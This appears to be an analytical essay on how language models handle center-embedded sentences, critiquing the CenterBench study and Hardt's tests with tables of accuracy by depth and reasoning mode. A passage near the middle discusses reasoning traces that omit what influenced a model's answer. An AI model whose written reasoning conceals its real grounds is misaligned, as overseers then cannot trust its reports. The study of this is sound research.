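Another objection is that the sentences are too artificial. The researchers reply that the events are possible and merely conflict with what people know about the world. That is true of a doctor delivering mail but hard to accept for a horse that basks toward a starfish. A better test would remove sentences like the horse one and check whether the gap changes. Madhusudan and colleagues averaged ten runs for each model without reasoning mode, but this does not solve the problem. With the temperature at zero, a model tends to give the same answer each time, and the evidence still comes from 30 sentences of each kind at each depth, including any awkward ones.

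The CenterBench paper also addresses the complaint that people hardly ever use such deeply nested sentences. It argues that testing models on unusual sentences, much as engineers test equipment under extreme conditions, shows whether they have learned general principles or only common patterns. For the same reason, it rejects the charge that CenterBench is just another grammar test. This argument justifies testing depth 6, but the results there are a poor guide to how often models misread ordinary text. Depths 1 and 2, where the average gaps were much smaller, are more relevant.

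The researchers argue that stopping the human test at depth 4 strengthens their case, because people already behaved differently from the models on sentences they could still understand. But the pilot had only one sentence per condition, so it can't establish such a difference.

### How the scoring could affect the gap

The scoring rules may also have made implausible sentences harder. The prompt required models to use the sentence's exact wording and to include the object in answers about actions. To answer "What did the judge do?" about the depth-5 sentence with the lawyer, a model had to produce "took food orders from the firefighter". A model has fewer chances to leave out a word in a short answer such as "ate the spider". This may be one reason the gap was larger for action questions than for agent questions, which need only a noun.

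The researchers scored the answers automatically. One program reduced words to their dictionary forms to match "chased" with "chase". Another compared the meaning of an answer with that of the correct one and required a similarity of at least 0.9. The first program lacked some forms of rare verbs such as "neigh", "bask" and "blare", which are typical of the implausible half. Researchers can add missing forms by hand, but the implausible half has more of them to find, so the program could have rejected more correct answers there. The similarity test could have favoured the implausible half instead, since two long phrases may count as similar even if they name different patients.

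A manual check would show how much these problems matter, but Madhusudan and colleagues report one only for the plausible half. The other results suggest that scoring errors explain little of the gap, because the scoring program evidently accepted most correct answers. At depth 1, the implausible sentences had the same kinds of verbs and were scored by the same rules, yet every model answered nearly all the easy questions correctly. With reasoning mode on, Claude also answered 91.9 percent of easy questions about implausible depth-6 sentences correctly.

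The problem of dividing up a row of verbs is harder to dismiss. It hardly arises at depth 1, where there are only two verbs, but it gets worse with every added clause, so it could contribute to a gap that widens with depth.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The simplest control would use exactly the same words in both halves. The shortage of verbs that kept Madhusudan and colleagues from reusing nouns is no obstacle if researchers start from the implausible sentences. Each noun there has a verb typical of the next noun, so moving every noun one place forward, and the first noun to the end, gives each verb its usual agent. The waiter sentence becomes:

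The mailman that the teacher that the police officer that the photographer that the waiter seated photographed read rights to lectured to delivered mail.

Now the waiter does the seating, the photographer takes the photograph and the mailman delivers the mail. The words, length and verb order are unchanged. If models still did much better on this version, vocabulary and unclear verb boundaries could not explain the difference.

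*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier, Qian and colleagues, 2020) has already tested simpler nested sentences using pairs that contain the same words. It compared "The painting that the artist painted deteriorated" with "The painting that the artist deteriorated painted". Only the order of the verbs differs, so a model that ignored word order would do no better than chance, or 50 percent.

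A different kind of control would keep the events the same and remove the nesting. *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) contains 30 pairs of sentences made from identical words. In one pair, "The actor who the doctor who the reporter watched visited called the dancer" describes the same events as "The reporter watched the doctor who visited the actor who called the dancer". The second version is much easier to follow because each verb comes right after its subject or the word "who". Researchers could rewrite CenterBench sentences this way. If the plausibility gap nearly disappeared, that would show that the models don't override structure whenever an event is unlikely, though they might still do so when the structure is hard to follow.

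To separate fallback from override in the nested sentences themselves, researchers would need to test neutral ones, in which any noun could plausibly go with any verb. Hardt tested nested sentences with interchangeable nouns, but on different models. Under the simple fallback model, Claude's accuracy on neutral sentences at depth 6 should be only a little above the 43 percent it achieved on implausible ones. On agent questions, lucky guesses among the six other nouns might raise it to about 53 percent. If Claude instead parsed every sentence and often overrode the result, its accuracy on neutral sentences should be close to 100 percent, because there would be no more plausible answer to choose. An accuracy in between would suggest a mixture.

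The neutral sentences would need the same kinds of verbs as the others. Psychologists learned this from the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in, while the word itself may name the same colour or a different one. Researchers compare these words with neutral items, such as "car" or a row of symbols, to measure how much a matching word helps and a conflicting one hinders. According to *Attention, memory and consciousness*, a 2026 review, the results are inconsistent across studies that use different neutral items. Similarly, neutral CenterBench sentences with short, common verbs could make override look more frequent than it is.

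Researchers could also learn more from the wrong answers that CenterBench has already collected. However, the noun that usually goes with a verb is almost always right next to the correct noun in the sentence, so a model that miscounts by one place can give the plausible answer by accident. If plausibility is responsible for the errors, models should choose that neighbour much more often than the one on the other side of the correct noun.

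As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a critique of CenterBench, repeated the experiment or run these controls on its sentences. The closest later work is *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026). In it, some models misread implausible sentences while doing a second task but understood the same sentences without it.

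## What changed when models reasoned step by step

With reasoning mode on, Claude's plausibility gap on easy questions almost disappeared. At depth 6 it fell from 37.9 points to 2.7, because Claude's accuracy on easy questions about implausible sentences rose from 43.0 percent to 91.9 percent. At the same depth, Gemini's gap fell from 21.9 points to 10.1, and DeepSeek's fell only from 25.5 to 20.7.

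Madhusudan and colleagues used the built-in reasoning settings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For DeepSeek, they switched to DeepSeek-R1, a separate model trained to reason before answering, so the DeepSeek comparison also reflects differences in training. The rules for the final answer stayed the same. The researchers asked each question once instead of ten times because reasoning is expensive.

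The table gives the percentage of easy questions answered correctly with reasoning on, again with plausible sentences before the slash.

| Depth | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gap | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gap | DeepSeek-R1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 / 99.2 | 0.8 | 80.0 / 88.3 | −8.3 | 98.4 / 99.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 99.5 / 93.4 | 6.1 | 83.9 / 83.3 | 0.6 | 94.5 / 93.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 97.9 / 93.4 | 4.5 | 87.1 / 83.4 | 3.7 | 95.0 / 90.9 | 4.1 |
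| 4 | 97.4 / 93.4 | 4.0 | 91.0 / 74.7 | 16.3 | 93.0 / 82.7 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 99.5 / 93.1 | 6.4 | 87.5 / 71.7 | 15.8 | 93.9 / 72.0 | 21.9 |
| 6 | 94.6 / 91.9 | 2.7 | 79.1 / 69.0 | 10.1 | 89.5 / 68.8 | 20.7 |

When Claude reasoned step by step, its accuracy on implausible sentences hardly changed between depth 2 and depth 6. It had often misread the same sentences when it had to answer immediately, so it could evidently work out their structure when it could write out the steps. A model that writes down each noun with its verb doesn't have to match all seven pairs at once. This fits the idea that Claude had been using plausibility as a fallback, since a model that parses a sentence successfully doesn't need to guess. It doesn't rule out override, because writing out the steps may also help a model reject a plausible but wrong answer.

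DeepSeek-R1 did well on both plausible and implausible sentences up to depth 3, but did much worse on implausible ones at greater depths. Reasoning removed most of DeepSeek's errors at depth 6, but a larger share of the remaining errors were on implausible sentences. DeepSeek-V3 made about one and a half times as many errors on implausible sentences as on plausible ones, while R1 made three times as many. For Claude, reasoning reduced this ratio from three to one and a half.

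Gemini got worse at depth 1, where its accuracy on plausible sentences fell from 97.2 to 80.0 percent. The form of its answers is a more likely cause than a lost ability to follow a single relative clause. At least one of its published answers leaves out the patient, which the scoring rules required. If that happened often, Gemini's scores at greater depths are also too low.

### Why the gap grew on other questions

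The gaps narrowed on easy questions, but the gap at depth 6 grew for all three models on medium questions and for two of them on hard questions.

| Gap at depth 6, without → with reasoning | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 37.9 → 2.7 | 21.9 → 10.1 | 25.5 → 20.7 |
| Medium | −1.7 → 13.1 | 12.6 → 19.8 | −0.4 → 8.6 |
| Hard | 2.4 → −2.0 | 1.0 → 9.1 | 2.0 → 17.1 |

Madhusudan and colleagues write that reasoning helped Claude more on implausible sentences and helped Gemini and DeepSeek more on plausible ones. At depth 6, the claim about Gemini and DeepSeek holds for medium and hard questions but not for easy ones. On easy questions, Gemini gained 24.5 points on plausible sentences and 36.3 on implausible ones, and DeepSeek gained 43.9 and 48.7.

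The wider gaps on hard questions don't necessarily mean that Gemini and DeepSeek relied more on meaning. On hard questions about depth-6 sentences, Gemini without reasoning scored only 7.2 percent for plausible sentences and 6.2 percent for implausible ones, too low for a large gap. With reasoning, it scored 32.7 and 23.6 percent. DeepSeek rose from below 20 percent on both kinds of sentence to 51.4 and 34.3 percent, and Claude reached about 60 percent on both.

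The results on medium questions are more puzzling, because both models scored lower on implausible sentences even at depth 1. With reasoning, Claude scored 94.2 percent on medium questions about plausible depth-1 sentences and 82.5 percent on those about implausible ones, although it answered nearly every easy question about the same sentences correctly. Gemini scored 94.2 and 80.0 percent. Without reasoning, Gemini had answered every medium question about the implausible depth-1 sentences correctly, so reasoning made it worse on some of the simplest sentences in the benchmark.

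Counting may be responsible, because half of the medium questions ask how many entities a sentence contains, and a careful count can be marked wrong. Given "The lawyer that the judge that the mayor appointed questioned prepared his case", Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini all listed the lawyer, the judge, the mayor and the case in their reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer). They answered four, but CenterBench accepts only three.

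Madhusudan and colleagues present these traces as examples of overthinking, in which Claude and DeepSeek start with the right answer and then become uncertain. But they give the right answer as four in that passage and as three in the table with the traces. By the benchmark's key, the models were wrong from the start, and DeepSeek came closest to the accepted answer when it considered excluding the case. Its trace goes back and forth for 2,658 tokens (words or pieces of words) over what counts as an entity. That is a reasonable question because the instruction is unclear, so the trace is weak evidence that reasoning spoils a correct parse.

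Many verb phrases in the implausible sentences also contain an extra noun, such as the siren in "blared the siren at". CenterBench repeats the counting question for every noun, so a model that miscounts one depth-1 sentence gets two answers wrong. Seven such sentences out of 30 would produce Claude's whole medium gap at that depth. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happened, and it can't be the full explanation for all three models, because DeepSeek-R1 also counted the lawyer's case but had no medium gap at depth 1.

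### The bicycle that "cycled around"

One trace comes from an implausible depth-6 sentence about vehicles:

The boat₁ that the train₂ that the ambulance₃ that the bicycle₄ that the spaceship₅ that the motorcycle₆ that the truck₇ sailed past₇ towed₆ lane-split past₅ orbited₄ cycled around₃ blared the siren at₂ whistled₁.

When asked what the bicycle did, Gemini answered "cycled around", but the correct answer is that it orbited the ambulance. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that Gemini gave this answer because it makes sense for a bicycle. The published trace, which they shortened, doesn't contain that reason. It includes a remark that the sentence has several nested clauses, the selected words "that the bicycle ... cycled around", and a remark that the matter is simple.

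A model could also reach the same answer, regardless of meaning, if it lost its place by one verb, because "cycled around" comes immediately after "orbited" in the row of verbs. In all the implausible sentences, the circular verb swap puts each noun's typical verb right after its correct one, except for the first noun, whose typical verb is at the far end of the row.

The paper pairs this trace with one in which Gemini got a plausible depth-6 sentence right. The question was again about the fourth noun, here a hawk, and Gemini answered "tracked the snake". The next verb, "startled", would also suit a hawk, so plausibility alone doesn't explain the right answer. Gemini may have kept its place more easily because the seven verbs in this sentence take up eight words, compared with thirteen in the sentence about vehicles, but one pair of sentences isn't enough to tell.

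### Who read rights to the mailman?

The other mistake was on the depth-4 sentence about the waiter. Its nouns are, in order, the waiter, the mailman, the teacher, the police officer and the photographer, and it ends "seated photographed read rights to lectured to delivered mail". When asked "Who read rights to the mailman?", Gemini replied "No response" in one setting and "nothing" in another, where it could adjust how much it reasoned to suit the question.

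Madhusudan and colleagues describe this as a refusal that occurs when the structure conflicts with world knowledge. On that reading, Gemini worked out that the teacher read the mailman his rights and then declined to report something so odd. Its trace contains a different parse:

| Verb | Correct agent | Agent in Gemini's trace | Usual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| seated | photographer | nobody (the photographer "is seated") | waiter |
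| photographed | police officer | photographer | photographer |
| read rights to | teacher | police officer | police officer |
| lectured to | mailman | teacher | teacher |
| delivered mail | waiter | waiter | mailman |

In this parse, the police officer reads the teacher's rights and nobody reads the mailman his rights, so Gemini was right to find no answer to the question. But it had no good way to reply, because the prompt allowed only an agent's name for agent questions, although it supplied set phrases such as "none" for some other question types. The apparent refusal therefore resulted from Gemini's parsing error.

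Gemini wrongly matched three verbs in the table with their usual agents. These errors look like a preference for meaning, but a single grammatical mistake is enough to produce all three. Gemini took "seated" as a description of the photographer, as in "the seated photographer". That left the second verb for the photographer, the third for the police officer and the fourth for the teacher, each one place away from the correct noun.

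The other two verbs help a little to separate the explanations. A model that matched verbs to their usual agents should have had the waiter do the seating and the mailman deliver the mail, but Gemini did neither. Its treatment of "seated" fits a slip better than a preference for plausible meaning. "Delivered mail" fits neither explanation, because a model that kept shifting by one place would also have given it to the mailman. Gemini apparently used the grammar to match the first noun with the last verb, which left the mailman without a verb. It didn't mention this, much as people often fail to notice that a nested sentence is missing a verb. Still, Gemini may have misread "seated" partly because the misreading made more sense of the rest of the sentence.

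A small change to the benchmark would separate the two explanations. If each noun had a verb typical of the noun two places further on, an error of one place would no longer give the plausible answer. This would require sentences of at least depth 3, to have enough nouns. With the existing sentences, researchers could look at questions about the innermost verb. Its usual agent is the first noun, at the other end of the sentence, so a model that chose that noun would probably be following meaning.

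DeepSeek-R1 and Claude both correctly answered "the teacher", but in very different ways. DeepSeek used 3,498 tokens. It correctly worked out that the photographer seated the police officer and that the police officer photographed the teacher, then got stuck on "read rights to lectured to", where one verb phrase ends and another begins. It could not establish that the teacher read rights to the mailman, and at one point it concluded that the sentence didn't give an answer. It never completed the parse, and finally chose the teacher as the only person who read rights to anyone.

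Claude used 601 tokens. It matched each noun to its verb, working outwards from the innermost noun. It then questioned the result and went through the nouns again, this time also naming each verb's patient, and reached the same parse. Madhusudan and colleagues label this trace "faithful reasoning", meaning that the text reflects how Claude arrived at its answer. The text contains a correct parse, but that alone doesn't show that Claude's answer came from it.

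### How far written reasoning can be trusted

The Gemini traces may be only summaries of the model's reasoning. According to Google's developer documentation, *Gemini thinking*, Gemini 2.5 models generate full thoughts but return only a summary. The CenterBench paper doesn't mention this. If its Gemini traces are summaries, they could omit a reason for choosing "cycled around" that was in the full reasoning, and their lengths can't be compared with those of other models' traces. Claude's trace is better evidence in this respect because, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returns its full reasoning, unlike the Claude 4 models.

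Even a complete trace can leave out what influenced the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B, and checking whether the trace mentions the hint when the model uses it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time. But *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than models without reasoning. Plausibility could also influence an answer without being mentioned, so the lack of any comment about meaning in Gemini's traces doesn't show that meaning had no effect.

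A muddled trace can also lead to a right answer, as DeepSeek's did. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on worked solutions to school mathematics problems with some of the words shuffled. These models were almost as accurate as models trained on clean solutions, but none of the reasoning they wrote passed a validity check. The paper cautions that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

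Written reasoning seems to matter more when the question is hard. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained small programs called probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still reasoning. On questions that mostly require recall, the probes could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the text revealed it. On difficult science questions, signs of the answer developed in the internal activity and the text together. Models backtracked almost only in responses where the probes also found large changes in the expected answer. DeepSeek's long hesitation over the mailman may therefore reflect real uncertainty, but nobody appears to have run such probes on CenterBench sentences.

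It is also hard to tell from a model's written reasoning which step decided its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's effect by restarting a model 50 times from each point in its reasoning on mathematics problems and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, two steps looked almost alike because both raised the possibility of an error. The first did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, but the second raised it from about 52 to 94 percent. Other language models that read the reasoning fell well short of identifying all the steps that mattered.

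The same method could show where in its reasoning DeepSeek settled on "the teacher". Researchers would restart the reasoning before and after the point where it got stuck on "read rights to lectured to", and again just before its last guess. If DeepSeek nearly always answered "the teacher" when restarted from the first point, most of the 3,498 tokens made little difference to the answer.

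## Nested clauses when plausibility gives no help

In "The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy", world knowledge gives no hint about who saw whom, because teachers, students and drivers can all see one another. Hardt built a test from such sentences, using a program that chose the words at random from seven nouns (teacher, student, driver, girl, man, woman and boy) and five verbs (saw, hit, likes, hates and knows). Some events are more likely than others, since drivers hit people more often than girls do, but because the words are chosen at random, these differences are as likely to mislead a model as to help it. Plausibility therefore can't explain why a model fails on these sentences.

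The basic question, "Who saw who?", is always about the innermost clause.

| Depth | Sentence | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The teacher the student saw is happy. | The student saw the teacher. |
| 2 | The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy. | The driver saw the student. |
| 3 | The teacher the student the driver the girl saw hit likes is happy. | The girl saw the driver. |
| 4 | The teacher the student the driver the girl the woman saw hit likes knows is happy. | The woman saw the girl. |

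In late 2024, Hardt tested four models from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the large (70B) and small (8B) versions of Meta's Llama 3. Each model had to name both the agent and the patient, and an answer counted only if it matched the correct one exactly. The prompt contained either no solved examples or five of the same depth as the test sentence. Each figure below is the percentage of 200 sentences that the model got right.

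| Model | Solved examples | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 100 | 50.0 | 38.5 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 90.0 | 84.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 54.5 | 35.5 | 11.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 100 | 88.5 | 58.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 | 84.5 | 64.0 | 53.5 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 76.0 | 46.5 | 21.0 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

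Without examples, GPT-4 fell from 100 percent at depth 1 to 19.5 percent at depth 4, so nesting alone can make a model fail badly. Its mistakes were also of one kind. Hardt sorted the first ten errors at each depth from 2 to 4, and in 28 of these 30 GPT-4 named the right agent but the wrong patient. The agent is simply the noun just before the verb. A model that always took that noun and picked the patient at random from the others would score 50 percent at depth 2, 33 percent at depth 3 and 25 percent at depth 4, which is close to what GPT-4 scored. (The error counts need some caution. They include ten errors at depth 2 with five examples, where the main results show none.)

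Five examples raised GPT-4's accuracy at depth 4 to 84.5 percent but lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy at every depth. Without examples, Llama 3 70B had beaten GPT-4 on all the sentences deeper than depth 1. The small Llama model got almost nothing right even at depth 1, which may mean it didn't answer in the required form.

Hardt also gave nine people four sentences at each of depths 1, 2 and 3, and they answered 89, 61 and 53 percent correctly. At depths 2 and 3 they did better than GPT-4 without examples and much worse than GPT-4 with five examples, though each human percentage is based on only 36 answers.

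### Counting positions instead of parsing

A model can answer "Who saw who?" at every depth of nesting without parsing the sentence. It can start at "saw" and move left, taking the first noun it reaches as the agent and the second as the patient.

Hardt tested for this strategy by adding a question about the next clause out. For the depth-2 sentence, the question is "Who hit who?", and the correct answer is that the student hit the teacher. Choosing the two nouns nearest the verb now gives the wrong answer, because the model has to skip both "saw" and "the driver".

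Without examples, GPT-4 got 16.5 percent of these questions right at depth 2, about as well as picking an agent and a patient at random from the three nouns. With five examples it got 90.5 percent. GPT-3.5 improved too, reaching 87.0 percent at depth 2 with 25 examples, but it never got above 35 percent at depth 4. Llama 3 70B never got above 22.5 percent at any depth.

A model could still answer the second question by counting words. Every noun phrase in these sentences has two words, so at depth 2 the agent is always the fourth word of the sentence and the patient is always the second. Hardt therefore ran the test again with some longer phrases, such as "the happy teacher" and "the young student". The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on the harder question in both versions.

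| Solved examples | Depth 2, equal lengths | Depth 2, mixed lengths | Depth 3, equal lengths | Depth 3, mixed lengths | Depth 4, equal lengths | Depth 4, mixed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 90.5 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 74.0 | 41.0 | 26.0 |
| 10 | 95.0 | 91.5 | 98.0 | 83.0 | 33.5 | 15.0 |
| 20 | 100 | 87.0 | 100 | 99.0 | 43.5 | 60.0 |

Mixing nouns with and without adjectives usually made the task harder, but GPT-4 can't have been relying on word counts at depths 2 and 3. Three of the seven nouns came with an adjective, so a fixed word count would have found both the agent and the patient in only about a third of the sentences. With examples, GPT-4 was right at least 74 percent of the time at these depths.

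GPT-4 could still have been counting nouns. At depth 2, the answer to the harder question is always the second noun, then the verb, then the first noun. The solved examples seem to have asked about the same clause as the test question, in which case GPT-4 could have copied this order from them without working out the nesting. Copying should be hardest at depth 4, where GPT-4's accuracy rose from 43.5 percent with 20 examples to 84.0 with 25, then fell to 69.0 with 30 (all with equal lengths).

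A stricter test would give examples at depths 1 and 2, then ask about a randomly chosen verb at depth 3 or 4, so that no single position would always be right. A model could still count verbs from the left and nouns from the right, but that rule is correct for sentences of this pattern, and it would be hard to say how it differs from a parse.

Language models can learn to follow either sentence structure or word order, depending on their training text. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small models to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the grammatical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every statement the models practised turning into a question fitted both rules. Some models also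 practised copying statements with a clause nested in the middle, and these strongly favoured the grammatical rule. In 50 training runs without such statements, no model learned that rule. The models had a vocabulary of only 72 words, so the result can't show what GPT-4 does. It does suggest that sentences with a single nested clause, which are common in English, could teach a model to follow structure even though deeper nesting is rare.

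### What the solved examples add

Hardt tentatively concludes that GPT-4 may already have learned the grammar of nested clauses and that the examples help it identify the task. Hardt also raises the objection that GPT-4 may instead have learned the pattern from the examples.

GPT-4's results at depth 1 count against the first explanation, at least in its simplest form. Without any examples, it answered every depth-1 question correctly and in the required form, so it evidently understood the question "Who saw who?" The examples must have helped with something specific to deeper sentences. They may have shown GPT-4 how to read a run of nouns with no "that" between them, which could otherwise look like a list or a mistake, or they may only have shown it where the answer was.

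Prompting made a very large difference on sentences where plausibility gave no help. GPT-4 could assign the roles correctly in these sentences, but at depth 2 and beyond it did so reliably only after seeing solved examples. The questions covered only the two innermost clauses, so a model could answer all of them correctly at depth 4 without working out that the teacher is the one who is happy.

In CenterBench, Madhusudan and colleagues gave the models rules for their answers but never showed them a sentence with its verbs matched to its nouns, so the models may have been able to parse more sentences than their scores suggest. They probably needed examples less than GPT-4 did, though, because CenterBench's sentences include "that", which marks where each clause begins.

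Solved examples might also shrink CenterBench's plausibility gap by improving parsing. But if the examples all had the same depth as the test sentence, a model could shrink the gap by learning where to look for the answer, without parsing any better. Examples at other depths would avoid this.

### Missing verbs

People often fail to notice when a nested sentence is missing one of its verbs, and GPT-4 did no better until it had seen ten solved examples. Hardt asked the model to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Half were complete, such as "The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy", and half were missing a verb, such as "The teacher the student the driver saw is happy", so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

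| Solved examples | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5 | 41.0 | 49.5 |
| 5 | 48.5 | 52.5 | 46.0 |
| 10 | 83.5 | 66.5 | 59.0 |

Given five examples, GPT-4 correctly identified who hit whom in nine out of ten depth-2 sentences, but it could not detect whether a verb like "hit" was missing. Its correct answers about roles are therefore weak evidence that it parsed the sentences completely. The tasks differ, though, because a question about who hit whom indicates that the sentence contains the verb "hit".

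Hardt considers GPT-4, when given ten examples, notably better than people, who had seven practice sentences in Gibson and Thomas's experiment. The comparison is loose because those people rated how acceptable each sentence was instead of judging it right or wrong.

According to *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions* (2026), the best current explanation of the human illusion is that readers imperfectly remember the words they have just read. Through a form of noisy-channel inference, they may reconstruct the sentence as a similar one with fewer nested clauses, which needs fewer verbs. It is less obvious why a language model would make the same mistake, because the whole sentence stays in its prompt.

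OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, made the same mistake. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked it, at its highest reasoning setting, whether "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John" is acceptable. It did not identify the missing verb. When they asked it to diagram the sentence, it added a second "met". They take failures like these as evidence that the model lacks basic principles of sentence structure.

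*Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) calls the argument from the diagram absurd, because a five-year-old can use language very well without being able to draw one. That is a fair reply, but the failure to notice the missing verb is more relevant to parsing. People fail in the same way, so this failure is poor evidence of a difference between models and people. Murphy and colleagues also tried only a few prompts and had no human scores for comparison.

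Asking a model for a judgment may also hide what it has learned. Researchers can instead check whether it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a matched ungrammatical one. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) did this for several kinds of sentence in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. Hardt reports that the models were nearly perfect on most of them, with the exception of center embedding, where people were also close to chance.

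### Newer models and nonsense words

Newer models do much better at depth 2 without seeing any nested examples. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested models on sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", with the question "Who did the student like?" The prompts included solved examples, but deliberately none with nested clauses, so the models couldn't copy the position of the answer. GPT-4.1 was right 90 percent of the time and GPT-5 98 percent. GPT-4 had scored only 50 percent at this depth without examples, though the sentences in that test lacked "that" and the model had to name both people.

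These questions are again about the innermost clause, where the patient is always the noun just before the agent, so a model could still answer them by position. There seem to be no comparable results for neutral English sentences at depths 3 and 4 from models released in 2026.

Nonsense words remove the help of meaning more completely. Murphy and colleagues told o3-mini to treat "glart" as both a noun for alien creatures and a verb meaning to please. This makes "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" a grammatical depth-1 sentence, meaning that creatures pleased by other creatures please others in turn. The model also accepted versions with one or three extra "glarts" at the end, which they consider ungrammatical. But a sentence made of one repeated word is an odd test, because a model could understand the grammar perfectly and still miscount the words.

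Li, Chen and Yu (2026) ran a larger test with meaningless words, using computer code, in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*. They gave models the grammar of an invented programming language for steering a robot and asked them to turn English instructions into code. They replaced keywords such as "loop" with random strings and nested the commands up to ten deep. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced code with exactly the right structure 39.5 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 10 percent of the time, even though the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

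When Li and colleagues restored the ordinary keywords for one model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, its accuracy rose only from 9.0 to 10.5 percent, or three more programs out of 200. This gives little support to their conclusion that models rely heavily on the meanings of familiar keywords. Nesting depth had a much larger effect. With meaningless keywords throughout, the same model got 39 percent of programs right at a maximum depth of 2 and 0.5 percent at 20. Writing code in an unfamiliar language is a different task from reading English, but here too deep nesting caused most of the difficulty.

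## Passives and datives under extra load

Plausibility can mislead readers even in a seven-word sentence. Grammatically, "The mother gave the candle the daughter" means that the candle received the daughter, but many people answer questions about it as if the daughter had received the candle. Linguists use the term "dative" for sentences about giving, and English has two kinds. A double-object dative puts the recipient first, as in "The mother gave the daughter the candle". A *to*-dative puts the gift first and marks the recipient with "to", as in "The mother gave the candle to the daughter".

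Short passives and datives allow a cleaner experiment than nested sentences. In CenterBench, the sentences grew longer and their verbs became harder to tell apart as the plausibility gap widened, so the wider gap has several possible explanations. With a passive or dative, researchers can keep the sentence the same and give the model a second task at the same time, such as arithmetic.

Some psychologists don't consider the plausible reading a mistake, because someone who writes "The mother gave the candle the daughter" has probably left out "to".

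### Noisy-channel inference

People drop words, add words and mishear each other. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, tested the idea that readers allow for such errors in a systematic way. On this view, a reader weighs how likely it is that anyone would mean something against how likely it is that a person who meant it would end up with these words. Bayes' rule combines the two:

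P(intended sentence | perceived sentence) ∝ P(intended sentence) × P(perceived sentence | intended sentence)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the prior, which is high for sentences that describe likely events. The second is the noise model, which is high when a small, common error would turn the intended sentence into the perceived one.

For example, suppose 500,000 people want to say that a mother gave a candle to her daughter, 500 want to say that she gave her daughter to a candle, and speakers leave out "to" once in 500 sentences. Then 1,000 people in the first group will say "The mother gave the candle the daughter" by accident, and the 500 in the second group will say it on purpose. Two out of three people who say the sentence mean that the daughter got the candle, so a listener who assumes this will usually be right.

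The table repeats the calculation for two other sentences, assuming that speakers wrongly add any particular word only once in 2,000 sentences and that the plausible meaning is again 1,000 times as common as the implausible one.

| Perceived sentence | Plausible sentence behind it | Slip needed | Chance of the slip (invented) | Chance that the speaker meant the plausible sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
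| The mother gave the candle the daughter. | The mother gave the candle to the daughter. | Drop "to" | 1 in 500 | 67% |
| The mother gave the daughter to the candle. | The mother gave the daughter the candle. | Add "to" | 1 in 2,000 | 33% |
| The girl was kicked by the ball. | The girl kicked the ball. | Add "was" and "by" | 1 in 4 million | Under 0.1% |

It is easier to assume that a speaker dropped a word than that they added one because, as Poliak explains in *It's not What You Say but How You Say It*, a dropped word comes from the sentence itself, while an added word could be any word in the language. "The mother gave the candle to the daughter" has eight words, so a speaker who drops one at random has a one in eight chance of dropping "to". A speaker who adds a word at random would have to pick "to" from many thousands. Real slips aren't random, and "to" is more likely to be added by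 mistake than a rare noun, so the true difference is probably much smaller.

People's answers in the 2013 experiments followed the same order. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* (Bader and Meng, 2025) reports that participants gave the literal answer about 50 percent of the time for implausible double-object datives and about 60 percent for implausible *to*-datives, compared with nearly 100 percent for plausible ones. For implausible actives and passives, they answered literally more than 90 percent of the time, according to *Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

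The theory also predicts that readers will trust the wording less and choose the plausible meaning more often if the surrounding sentences contain many errors. If many of the surrounding sentences describe absurd events, readers should conclude that the writer means them and take the wording literally. Gibson and colleagues confirmed both predictions.

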